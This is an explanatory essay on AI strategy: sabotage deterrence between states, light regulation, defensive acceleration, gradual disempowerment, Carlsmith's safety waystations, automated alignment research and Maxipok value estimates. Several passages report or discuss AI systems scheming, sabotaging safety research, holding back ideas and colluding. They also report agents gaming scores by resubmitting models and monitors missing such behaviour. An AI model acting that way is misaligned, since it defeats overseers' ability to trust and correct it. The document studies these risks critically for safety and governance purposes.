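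Speed matters more, because a state must detect a dangerous project, decide what to do and disable it before the rival reaches a decisive advantage. If, to use invented figures, detection takes three months, the decision two and the attack one, deterrence fails against any project that needs less than six months. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption behind the plan: that dangerous progress has some level that states can monitor and interrupt in time. David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs.

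Detection may be the weakest step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to track each other's progress than the plan assumes. Large training runs are hard to hide, but a rival might leave no visible sign if it could reach the dangerous level by giving an existing model a little more training.

MAIM also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but vulnerable enough for a rival government to spy on and sabotage them. Nearly every plan that Delaney and colleagues compared would benefit from better cybersecurity at AI companies, but a government that wanted MAIM to work might have to stop short of the best protection available. It would be hard to persuade American voters to leave laboratories vulnerable to break-ins by Chinese intelligence.

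Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also objected that sabotage would leave a state little worse off than giving up its project voluntarily, so a state with even a small chance of escaping sabotage may as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centres, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state some reason to hold back, but the main reason is the risk of a wider war, which both sides are trying to avoid.

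Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%);
- if so, China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%);
- if both are true, the United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war (60%).

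Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Someone who gave each claim 80% would get about 51%, so modest differences of opinion change the result a lot.

Each claim is open to doubt. Many influential people in China are sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and even an early superintelligence might be unable to disable every nuclear missile. China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing the models. It would also struggle to decide when to act, because the United States could add computing power in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this last point, which is that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. The United States hasn't said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet its rivals haven't destroyed its power grid. But nobody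 wants to launch such an attack, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving AI.

If China did attack, American leaders might think giving in would look weak, or might move development into underground sites. Delaney thinks they would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China offered to slow down too. America could try to remove China's motive for attacking by promising not to use superintelligence against it. That promise would be hard to enforce once America had overwhelming power, though developers might train the system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

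Whether states will deter each other in this way is a separate question from whether that would be good. Delaney compares a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American victory without interference. Someone might accept a considerable risk of war to get the slowdown if they think alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay, but not if they expect alignment to be easy or would hate to share the future with the Chinese government.

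Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to lead to slow development that the rivals supervise together, rather than last for decades. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, and inspections would reduce the chance of an attack based on a mistake. If governments also dismantled some data centres, so that nobody could break away quickly, the arrangement would come close to the Off Switch.

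The best reason to take MAIM seriously is that it offers a route to an agreement between states that don't trust each other. They would probably have to reach that agreement quickly, because each act of sabotage shows the victim which weakness to repair, so the threat may become less effective each time it is carried out. Even if two governments felt safe from each other, they could still let their companies rush for profit and build a misaligned system.

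### Competing companies under light regulation

The "Light-Touch" scenario is the closest to the present. Company executives decide what to build, while the government helps with security, buys AI for its own use and perhaps limits the most reckless competition. People get the economic benefits quickly. China has less cause for alarm than it would with a military project, and several companies can check one another's power.

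MIRI's team has seen no credible account of how light regulation could last. It expects governments to take more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. It can imagine the scenario ending in American military dominance, in defences strong enough to make other countries' AI harmless, or in an international agreement that countries can verify. Light regulation therefore mostly postpones the choice between other target states. That could be sensible if people use the time to prepare, but companies may meanwhile release systems that nobody can withdraw.

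In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) makes a more positive case for competition and wide access. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote the essay in his own name. OpenAI profits from selling access to its models, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

Barak is especially afraid that a small, unelected group, or AI itself, will rule everyone else. Reserving the best systems for governments and trusted companies makes this more likely, as does reducing the number of competitors. A government could use AI to watch its opponents and make decisions about them at a scale that would once have required thousands of willing officials. Legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens need strong AI of their own to keep up. Barak would rather rely on them than on the good character of a government's AI systems,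 because he doesn't want machines to decide when to defy elected leaders.

He also describes how restrictions could lead to war. In his scenario, terrorists use AI in an attack, and a frightened American government stops the general release of new models. Companies and security agencies keep using them privately. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, and China begins a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

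Barak does accept some controls if they are narrow and address measurable risks. He thinks it is worth having models refuse dangerous questions about biology, mainly to gain time for better defences. Monitoring may deter people more than refusals do. A North Korean officer has little to lose by asking an American system for help if the worst outcome is a refusal, but he may not ask if doing so could expose his whole plan. Barak would also keep a verified pause as an option, though he warns that it could protect today's leading companies from new rivals.

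Barak argues, less convincingly, that if a system is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, its developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. But a public system has far more potential attackers. If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass death, a system with a billion users would have a hundred such users, and monitoring that caught 95% of them would miss five (both rates are invented). Barak acknowledges that the two settings differ, and replies that failures are easier to miss in a closed one. That is true of accidents, but a biological attack may need to succeed only once to cause mass death.

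The monitoring itself depends on AI. Barak thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning they may misunderstand a task or cheat at it but don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. So he thinks one model can monitor another without the two colluding. He admits this could change as models improve. If it did, the AI systems he wants legislators and journalists to use for oversight would become untrustworthy at the same time as the systems they monitor.

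More companies also means more chances of an accident. If each of five companies had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6%. But a monopoly with the same 2% risk would be worse if it also had a 15% chance of becoming a tyranny and competition removed most of that danger. These figures are also invented. MIRI's team doubts that competition would help so much. A few companies could all become immensely rich while everyone else lost influence, and one of them could still use extortion to seize power.

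### Many developers and strong defences

Defensive acceleration would keep a world with many developers stable by making most attacks fail, so nobody would have to control every developer. Such a world could last indefinitely as long as its defences kept up with the threats.

How much AI capacity defenders need depends on how hard defence is compared with attack. Suppose attackers have a fraction *a* of the world's AI capacity, and stopping one unit of attack takes *k* units of defence. Defenders can keep up if *ka* is no more than 1 − *a*. If attackers have 10%, defenders can keep up even when defence takes nine times as much capacity as attack, though they would then have none left for anything else. If defence takes three times as much, they would use 30% of the world's capacity on defence and keep 60% for other purposes. The model is crude, but it shows why defenders could win even where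 attack takes less capacity than defence, as long as responsible actors hold most AI capacity.

Barak thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies assign their programmers to new features instead of security, and because hospitals and town halls can't afford staff to install every update. Cheap AI could secure the software and install the updates, and might eventually produce mathematical proofs that important programs are free of certain faults. Attackers may still do better for a while, because they often adopt new tools sooner.

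He is less sure about biology, and MIRI's team is pessimistic. A defence against digital attacks doesn't help against an engineered virus, so defenders must succeed in every field where a small group could kill huge numbers of people. They can't rely on deterring someone who expects to die in the attack. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines faster would all reduce the danger, and would also help against natural diseases. Some weapons may still be so much easier to use than to stop that governments have to restrict the materials or the knowledge, in which case a plan for strong defences would need some of the controls it was meant to replace.

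The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want policy to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology. They think restricting AI to a few approved developers would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on those few. Their approach makes good sense if they are right about the pace. But if AI research is largely automated within a couple of years, new threats could appear much faster than hospitals and governments can adapt.

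A more ambitious hope for a world with many developers is that people and their AI systems will gradually become much better at making agreements. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it is too hard to find the other parties, work out what they want and check that they keep their promises. AI could negotiate on behalf of millions of people at once, and new monitoring tools could show that each side had complied without revealing its secrets. Groups that cooperated could share the cost of defences and still have resources left for the things that make life good. Powerful newcomers, including AI systems, might then gain more by joining than by attacking.

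People could start on this path now, without waiting for a treaty. But it requires that progress be gradual, that most AI systems be reasonably well aligned, and that nobody gain a decisive advantage before the groups are strong. Trade also tends to give the most to those who already have the most, and people with nothing to offer may be left out. Rapid growth would ease this problem only if everyone started with a share of it.

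### Could competition wear away human control?

A world with many developers could avoid every war, coup and terrorist attack and still go badly if people slowly lost power to AI, a process Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments and companies have usually had to pay some attention to ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, that need disappears. Each step may be sensible by itself. For example, a bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and an army lets AI choose targets because its enemy's AI is faster. Organisations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so people lose power even though nobody intends it.

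The process doesn't require misaligned AI. Even if a system does exactly what its company wants, competition can force the company to want things that are bad for people. Having many developers doesn't protect against this and may increase the competitive pressure.

How fast this happens depends on how much human control slows growth. In an example with invented growth rates, two groups of companies start with equal wealth. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 25% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 30%. The first group would have about 31% of their combined wealth after 20 years and about 12% after 50. If the rates were 30% and 100% instead, it would have little more than 1% after ten years. There would be decades to respond to the smaller gap in growth rates, but very little time to respond to the larger one. In both cases, the first group's owners would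 be far richer than they are today but would have less and less influence over the world.

Barak relies on democracy to prevent at least the economic part of this. He expects voters to make governments act if AI causes widespread hardship, and rapid growth would give governments the money to do so. This answer works while governments still need people's cooperation, but it becomes weaker later because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less to fear from ignoring an election. Democracies would therefore have to pass the necessary laws while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

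Hendrycks and colleagues, who also worry about this slow loss of control, suggest giving citizens shares of computing power. People would then own something the economy needed even if it no longer needed their work. If people could sell their shares, many would do so in a bad year, and ownership would become concentrated again. A right that people could rent out but not sell would last longer, provided the government continued to respect it.

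Some optimists think good values can survive competition because honesty and fairness help groups cooperate. Cooperation does have great advantages, but it wouldn't necessarily keep humans in control. AI systems could be honest with one another and trade to their mutual benefit in an economy where no human decided anything important.

A better response is to limit what competitors can do. For example, a law could require that people be able to understand and reverse any major decision about credit, policing or war. If every bank had to follow the rule, no bank would lose business by obeying it. Democracies already limit competition in this way when they ban child labour or require safety equipment in factories. The rule would slow some decisions, and in a war a government might abandon it within hours. It would also have to apply across borders, since banks and armies have foreign rivals.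 A world of many developers could therefore do without a central authority over AI research, but governments would still need to agree on which decisions must stay under human control.

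## Milestones in safety research and collective judgement as targets

Milestones in research and judgement can appeal to people who disagree about who should control AI. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several such milestones, along with a few arrangements of power. He calls them waystations, meaning milestones short of the final goal that people can plan around now. In a later essay in the same series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he discloses that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.

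### What gets a civilisation through

Carlsmith counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. In "victory", people keep control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits. Which outcomes are possible depends partly on the "problem profile", his term for the technical facts that nobody can change, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AI that schemes against its developers. The "competence profile" is the range of problems that a civilisation would survive.

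The overall chance of avoiding failure is the average of the chances of surviving each version of the problem, weighted by how likely each version is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50% chance of being easy, 30% of being moderately hard and 20% of being very hard, and that humanity's chances of survival in these cases are 95%, 50% and 5%. The total is about 64%. Raising the chance of survival in the moderate case by ten percentage points would add three points to the total, while the same increase in the very hard case would add two. Carlsmith concludes that people should look for the most valuable improvements they can make rather than insist on safety in every possible case, but he is disturbed by how many plans seem to accept death if the problem turns out to be hard.

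Three capacities, which Carlsmith calls security factors, matter most. Safety progress raises the limit on how powerful a system developers can build safely. Risk evaluation shows them where that limit lies and how close they are to it. Capability restraint lets them stop before crossing it. Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, who need a lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear. Healthy institutions and good public debate strengthen all three.

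A commenter on *AI for AI safety*, the next essay in the series, objected that safety depends on much more than a system's capability. The same model might be safe when it answers questions and dangerous when it controls a bank's computers. Carlsmith accepts that a single scale is a simplification. His three capacities don't depend on that scale, but the objection means that no single test score can show that a developer is within its safe limit.

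### The waystations

Carlsmith mentions only a few ways people could wrongly believe they had reached a waystation. Most of those in the right-hand column below are possibilities his descriptions suggest.

| Waystation | What it would make possible | What could make it a false arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Global pause | More time for safety research | Secret projects continue |
| Enhanced human labour | Abler researchers who have human motives by default | The enhancement distorts their values, or they seize power |
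| Automated alignment researchers | Expert-level safety research at much greater speed | The work contains errors that reviewers miss |
| A narrow "scientist AI" | Faster progress on, say, brain emulation | The system has broader abilities than its developers think |
| AI that helps with a pause | Better monitoring, negotiation and enforcement | Governments have the tools but not the will |
| Formal verification | Proof that a system has a given safety property | The proof covers the wrong property |
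| Much more transparent AI | Direct checks on a system's aims | The part that people can read isn't what drives its behaviour |
| A safety-minded global coalition | Shared limits that members can enforce | The strongest developers stay outside |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Restraint between rivals who don't trust each other | Rivals detect a dangerous project too late |
| Ban on autonomous general agents | Useful tools without systems that pursue long plans | Users build agents out of permitted tools |
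| Much better risk forecasting | Developers know when to stop | Tests miss behaviour that appears only in real use |

He says that with a good waystation, it is clear why the rest of the path is easier from there. One commenter pointed out that some waystations could also be endgames.

Enhanced human labour means much better human thinking than is available now. Its most powerful form would be whole brain emulation, a copy of a person's brain that runs on computers. Researchers could run many copies at high speed, which biological enhancement would not allow. Carlsmith understood MIRI's leaders to favour a global pause followed by enhanced humans solving alignment. The plan is appealing because a faithful copy of a decent person should have decent motives from the start, whereas developers would have to train good motives into an AI.

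He doubts this is as safe as it sounds. People can live alongside each other largely because society limits what any one person can do. There is little historical evidence that humans turn down power over everyone else when they have a good chance of getting it. An emulated person might also resist being corrected or switched off more than a well-designed AI would. The technology could also take a long time to develop, which might require a long pause first.

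The goal of better risk forecasting can seem to have been met when it hasn't, and something like this has already happened. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Those tests should help catch a repeat, but they are weak evidence that the next unfamiliar problem would be detected in time.

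### Automating alignment research

The milestone that interests Carlsmith most is AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could work out how to build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP. They might manage the MVP even if the superintelligence were beyond them, and it could then help with the remaining work. Without it, AI might speed up the development of more powerful systems while safety research still depended on a small number of much slower people.

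An alignment MVP doesn't require people to hand over control, because they could still supervise the research and step in when they saw a problem. The best time for this would be what *AI for AI safety* calls a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety but not enough to overpower humanity. Carlsmith isn't sure that people will be able to benefit from such a period, especially for long.

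The plan could fail because the AI secretly sabotages its work or holds back its best ideas. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests an independent organisation that would reward such systems for admitting their real aims, never lie to them, and keep promised payments in escrow. The plan could also fail because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train AI on, or because companies don't give the researchers enough computing power or time.

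In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how automated alignment research could fail even if no AI is scheming. They picture a chain in which people and one generation of AI study the next, estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, and deploy it if that probability is high enough. The new generation then helps to assess its own successor. A convincing but wrong estimate anywhere in the chain could lead to deploying a misaligned system.

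Combining evidence from many studies could create false confidence if the studies share the same errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. But if there were a 5% chance that all ten shared a blind spot that hid the scheming, the chance would be at least 5%. Studies done by copies of one AI model are likely to share mistakes because the copies have the same training. Developers also train these models to win human approval, which tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are worst at noticing. Some of the models' mistakes would also be ones a person is unlikely to make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals what it is.

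Scientists usually discover such errors through later experiments, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. He would automate that part first and use it to find better ways of checking the more conceptual part. This seems the right order, but someone still has to judge whether a good test result is any evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically unreliable on that kind of question.

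### What two experiments found

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of the part that is easiest to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, inventing claims and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and submit it for scoring. The rules forbade training the model on answers from a stronger one.

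The researchers scored each new method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one, so a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one reduced the whole score to zero. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

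For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no clear difference.

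Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. In its summary, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that its agents closed with the 20% that human researchers closed, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, according to the same summary.

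Anthropic's summary says the fixes didn't degrade general capabilities, but the full report shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study with a more modest title, says the methods "largely" preserve capability.

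A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor was itself Opus 4.8, and the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

In a smaller trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. This is closer to what Carlsmith's plan requires, because a weaker system was improving a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

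In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model is facing data unlike its training data. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

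They rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents handled all the engineering and started with sensible hypotheses, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers found many of the same faults that the human experts did, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses.

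Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders, who had spent months working on the same questions, knew that AI had written the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI progress is unlikely. The scores are low enough that a modest bias probably wouldn't change the verdict, though it might affect the team's explanation of why the agents failed.

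The two studies are compatible. The agents could find improvements quickly when given a fault and a way to score it, but they did badly when they had to decide what evidence would answer a question. People could easily call the first ability "automated alignment research" and think they had reached Carlsmith's waystation. Neither study shows that AI can discover an unknown kind of misalignment, judge whether a successor is scheming, or do honest work when it has a reason not to. The studies also don't show that the waystation is far away, since both relied mainly on a model that companies have already improved on.

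They also leave open whether safety research will keep pace with the rest of AI research. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. A better test of arrival would give agents unpublished alignment questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did with AI research more broadly. It would also hide serious flaws in some of the evidence to see whether the agents report them.

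### Helping people reason and negotiate

Some strategists would like AI to improve human judgement before AI becomes powerful enough to make the largest decisions dangerous. Leaders might then notice a bad plan sooner, or find a deal they would have missed. Better judgement would help whichever countries or companies were in charge, even if alignment turned out to be easy. It might also bring people closer to good reflective governance.

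*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) describes a series of tools that could improve collective judgement using AI available soon. Some would trace where a claim came from and how reliable it is. Others, described in *Design sketches for angels-on-the-shoulder*, would help individuals handle difficult situations in ways they would feel good about later. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes tools that would let people get a forecast as easily as they run a web search, and explore the likely results of a decision before making it.

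Forethought's list of concrete projects explains why such tools might matter beyond their individual users. Politicians and pundits would have more reason to be careful if software automatically compared their past predictions and promises with what happened. Finance companies might pay for similar ratings of corporate statements. In negotiations over many issues, AI could search through far more possible compromises than diplomats can. It could also check whether each side had kept an arms-control agreement without exposing either side's secrets.

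These are sketches of what people might build, and we still lack evidence that the tools would improve real decisions. Exploring the results of a decision also requires answering conditional questions, which AI has handled less well than ordinary forecasts. The world could appear to reach this target without reaching it if a government consulted forecasts that looked excellent but made the same decisions as before, or if everybody relied on the same few models and made the same mistakes.

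### Changing what comes first

Such tools are most useful if they arrive before the dangers they are meant to help with. Forethought, in its essay on AI's first big effects, argues that people can influence this order. If AI reshapes the economy first, society may learn to handle capable systems by trial and error, though inequality and political turmoil may grow. If AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, they may be better prepared for what follows. Funders and companies could make the second path more likely by investing in the relevant tools, helping people adopt them, and slowing the adoption of some other technologies.

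Forethought thinks that getting AI to reason well about strategy and philosophy even three to six months sooner "could be a huge deal". It suggests collecting training examples from people with good judgement, building benchmarks and preparing to spend far more than $100 million on running the models.

How much this achieves depends on the size of the gap. For example, if good negotiation tools were 24 months away and AI that can automate AI research were 20 months away, getting the tools six months sooner would reverse the order. If automated AI research were only 12 months away, the tools would still come too late, and governments might need another year to trust them. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, which has far more funding than tools for diplomats. It is therefore probably easier to change the order for particular tools that need little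 new technology than for AI's effects as a whole.

### Tools for conspirators

People planning a coup or fixing prices also need to find allies, agree on terms and trust one another. To use invented numbers, if each of ten conspirators had an independent 10% chance of betraying the plot, it would have about a 35% chance of staying secret. If a tool for checking each other's loyalty cut each person's chance of betrayal to 1%, the plot's chance of staying secret would rise to about 90%. Honest groups would benefit from the same tool, but they can already use contracts and courts, so conspirators might gain more.

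AI agents might collude too. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. This is a reason to test agents in groups as well as individually before letting them negotiate on people's behalf, though it isn't evidence of secret cooperation.

Governments have long experience of fighting collusion between people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) sorts their methods into five groups: punishments, leniency and whistleblower rewards, monitoring, market design, and governance. Some of these should carry over well to AI, since auditors can read AI agents' messages more easily than they can listen in on people's private conversations. Leniency for cartel members who confess may be less effective. It works partly because each member fears that another will confess first, and AI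 agents that could reliably check each other's loyalty would lose much of that fear.

Forethought shares some of this concern. As its title indicates, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* is limited to tools that favour defenders, and its list of projects includes a warning that automated intelligence-gathering could help bad actors or expose military weaknesses. Developers can choose what to build first. Software that checks whether countries are obeying a published treaty would be of little use to people plotting a coup, while a general-purpose service for verifying secret promises would be very useful to them.

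## Estimating what a target state is worth

No government or funder can pursue every candidate state, and the candidates are hard to compare directly. A halt to AI development, one country's lead in AI and a breakthrough in alignment research have little in common, except that each would change the probabilities of different futures. Most attempts to value these states start from those changes in probability.

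### The value of a state and the gain from an action

Give each possible long-run outcome *o* a value *v*(*o*), where human extinction counts as 0 and a future about as good as humanity could achieve counts as 1. Outcomes worse than extinction have negative values. The value of a target state *s* is the sum, over all the outcomes, of the probability of each outcome given *s* times its value:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) × *v*(*o*)

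This invented example has three outcomes, and compares two target states with what happens if nobody reaches either of them:

| State | Catastrophe (value 0) | Mediocre future (0.4) | Near-best future (1) | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Drift | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.2 |

State A is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, which is 0.6. It is clearly the best of the three to be in, but it may still be the wrong one to aim for. An action that makes one state more likely makes something else less likely, so the gain from the action is:

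gain = Δ*p* × [*V*(*s*) − *V*(*d*)]

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the probability of *s*, and *d* is the state that *s* displaces. Suppose a funder could use its budget to raise the probability of A by 1 percentage point or that of B by 5, and that either would displace drift. The gain from working on A is 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.004, and the gain from working on B is 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.010. The funder should aim for B, because it would have to raise the probability of A by 2.5 points to do as much good.

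The comparison depends heavily on what each state displaces. A campaign for a modest treaty may draw supporters away from an ambitious one. If a fraction *x* of B's extra five points came from A and the rest from drift, the gain from working on B would be 0.010 × (1 − 2*x*). A would be the better aim if *x* were above 30%, and campaigning for B would do more harm than good if *x* were above 50%.

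*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) similarly divides the value of a state of affairs into its significance, meaning its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, meaning how long it lasts. To estimate how much of that value is due to a particular decision, it adds a third factor, contingency, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If countries would have signed the same treaty five years later anyway, a campaigner who gets it signed now has gained only five years of it. Those years could still be worth a great deal if they included the most dangerous part of the AI transition.

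Someone also has to decide how much each outcome is worth. Karnofsky thought this deserved research of its own. His examples of long-run outcomes included a world run by misaligned AI, a huge civilisation whose leaders care little about whether anyone flourishes, and a small utopia that a misaligned AI leaves alone. He found that most people who had thought about the question were committed to an ethical system in which little mattered except the chance of utopia or, for others, the chance of dystopia. He doubted that they would endorse this after reflection, and hoped researchers could find compromise values that people with different ethics would accept.

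### Whether survival is nearly all that matters

The sum would be much simpler under Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which is that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A strategist who followed it would rank target states only by their risk of catastrophe, without estimating how good the future would be if catastrophe were avoided.

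MacAskill and Assadi argue that this can lead to harmful choices. In their example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone on Earth with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the diversity of cultures and moral views, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Under Maxipok, governments should create this world government.

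To show what goes wrong, they divide the impact of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* marking the baseline and *x* the action:

impact = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

They call the part before the plus sign existential impact and the part after it trajectory impact. If *K*_b is 1, the world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. The total is −0.04, so people would be better off accepting the risk.

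This result depends on the risk being limited to one century. If it stayed at 1% in every later century, the total risk would pass 5% after six centuries, and the world government might be the better choice. The result also depends on the harm lasting. If people could overthrow the government after 200 years and recover fully, a 5% loss over that period would be very little of the value of a very long future.

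MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact alone. The argument for this claim starts from a premise they call Dichotomy, which says that possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other worth a great deal, and that no action could produce anything in between. The argument also requires that people can change the odds of landing in each cluster, and that differences within a cluster are small. Bostrom himself wrote in 2013 that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

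#### Arguments for two clusters

One reason to expect two clusters is that civilisations might converge. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible path. On this view, a society that had achieved 1% of what was possible would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

Greater wealth might lead people to devote a larger share of their resources to moral aims. Selfish desires tend to weaken as people get richer, since a tenth house adds less to life than the first, but the wish to do good may not weaken as much. Someone who owned a galaxy might therefore devote nearly all of it to moral aims, even if they cared about those aims only slightly.

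MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires may never run out, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems for the sake of having them. People may also have mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

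A commenter on a summary of the paper thought convergence was more likely among people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, because they could gradually come to agree by sharing evidence. Someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows have no factual question to settle. This seems correct, but it leaves open how many powerful people would want to do what is right in this open-ended sense.

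Another reason to expect two clusters is that goodness might have a ceiling. In one possible future, a hundred billion people live happily and freely on a restored Earth or beyond it, with hardly any suffering. MacAskill and Assadi share the common intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving this one up for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If this future is close to the ceiling, most civilisations that survive might get that close.

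The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to reach but well above the present world. A worse problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem about ten times as bad as one. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems, so even a minute chance that someone would fill them with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. People who accepted this might conclude that they should promote extinction, which is the opposite of Maxipok.

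A commenter answered that future beings who preferred death to life would probably be able to end their lives, so vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely unless someone creates them as a threat. This makes such a future less probable, but the argument still fails unless the probability is enormously lower.

The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If the gap is that large, a civilisation that makes valorium has an extremely good future, and any other future is worth almost nothing by comparison.

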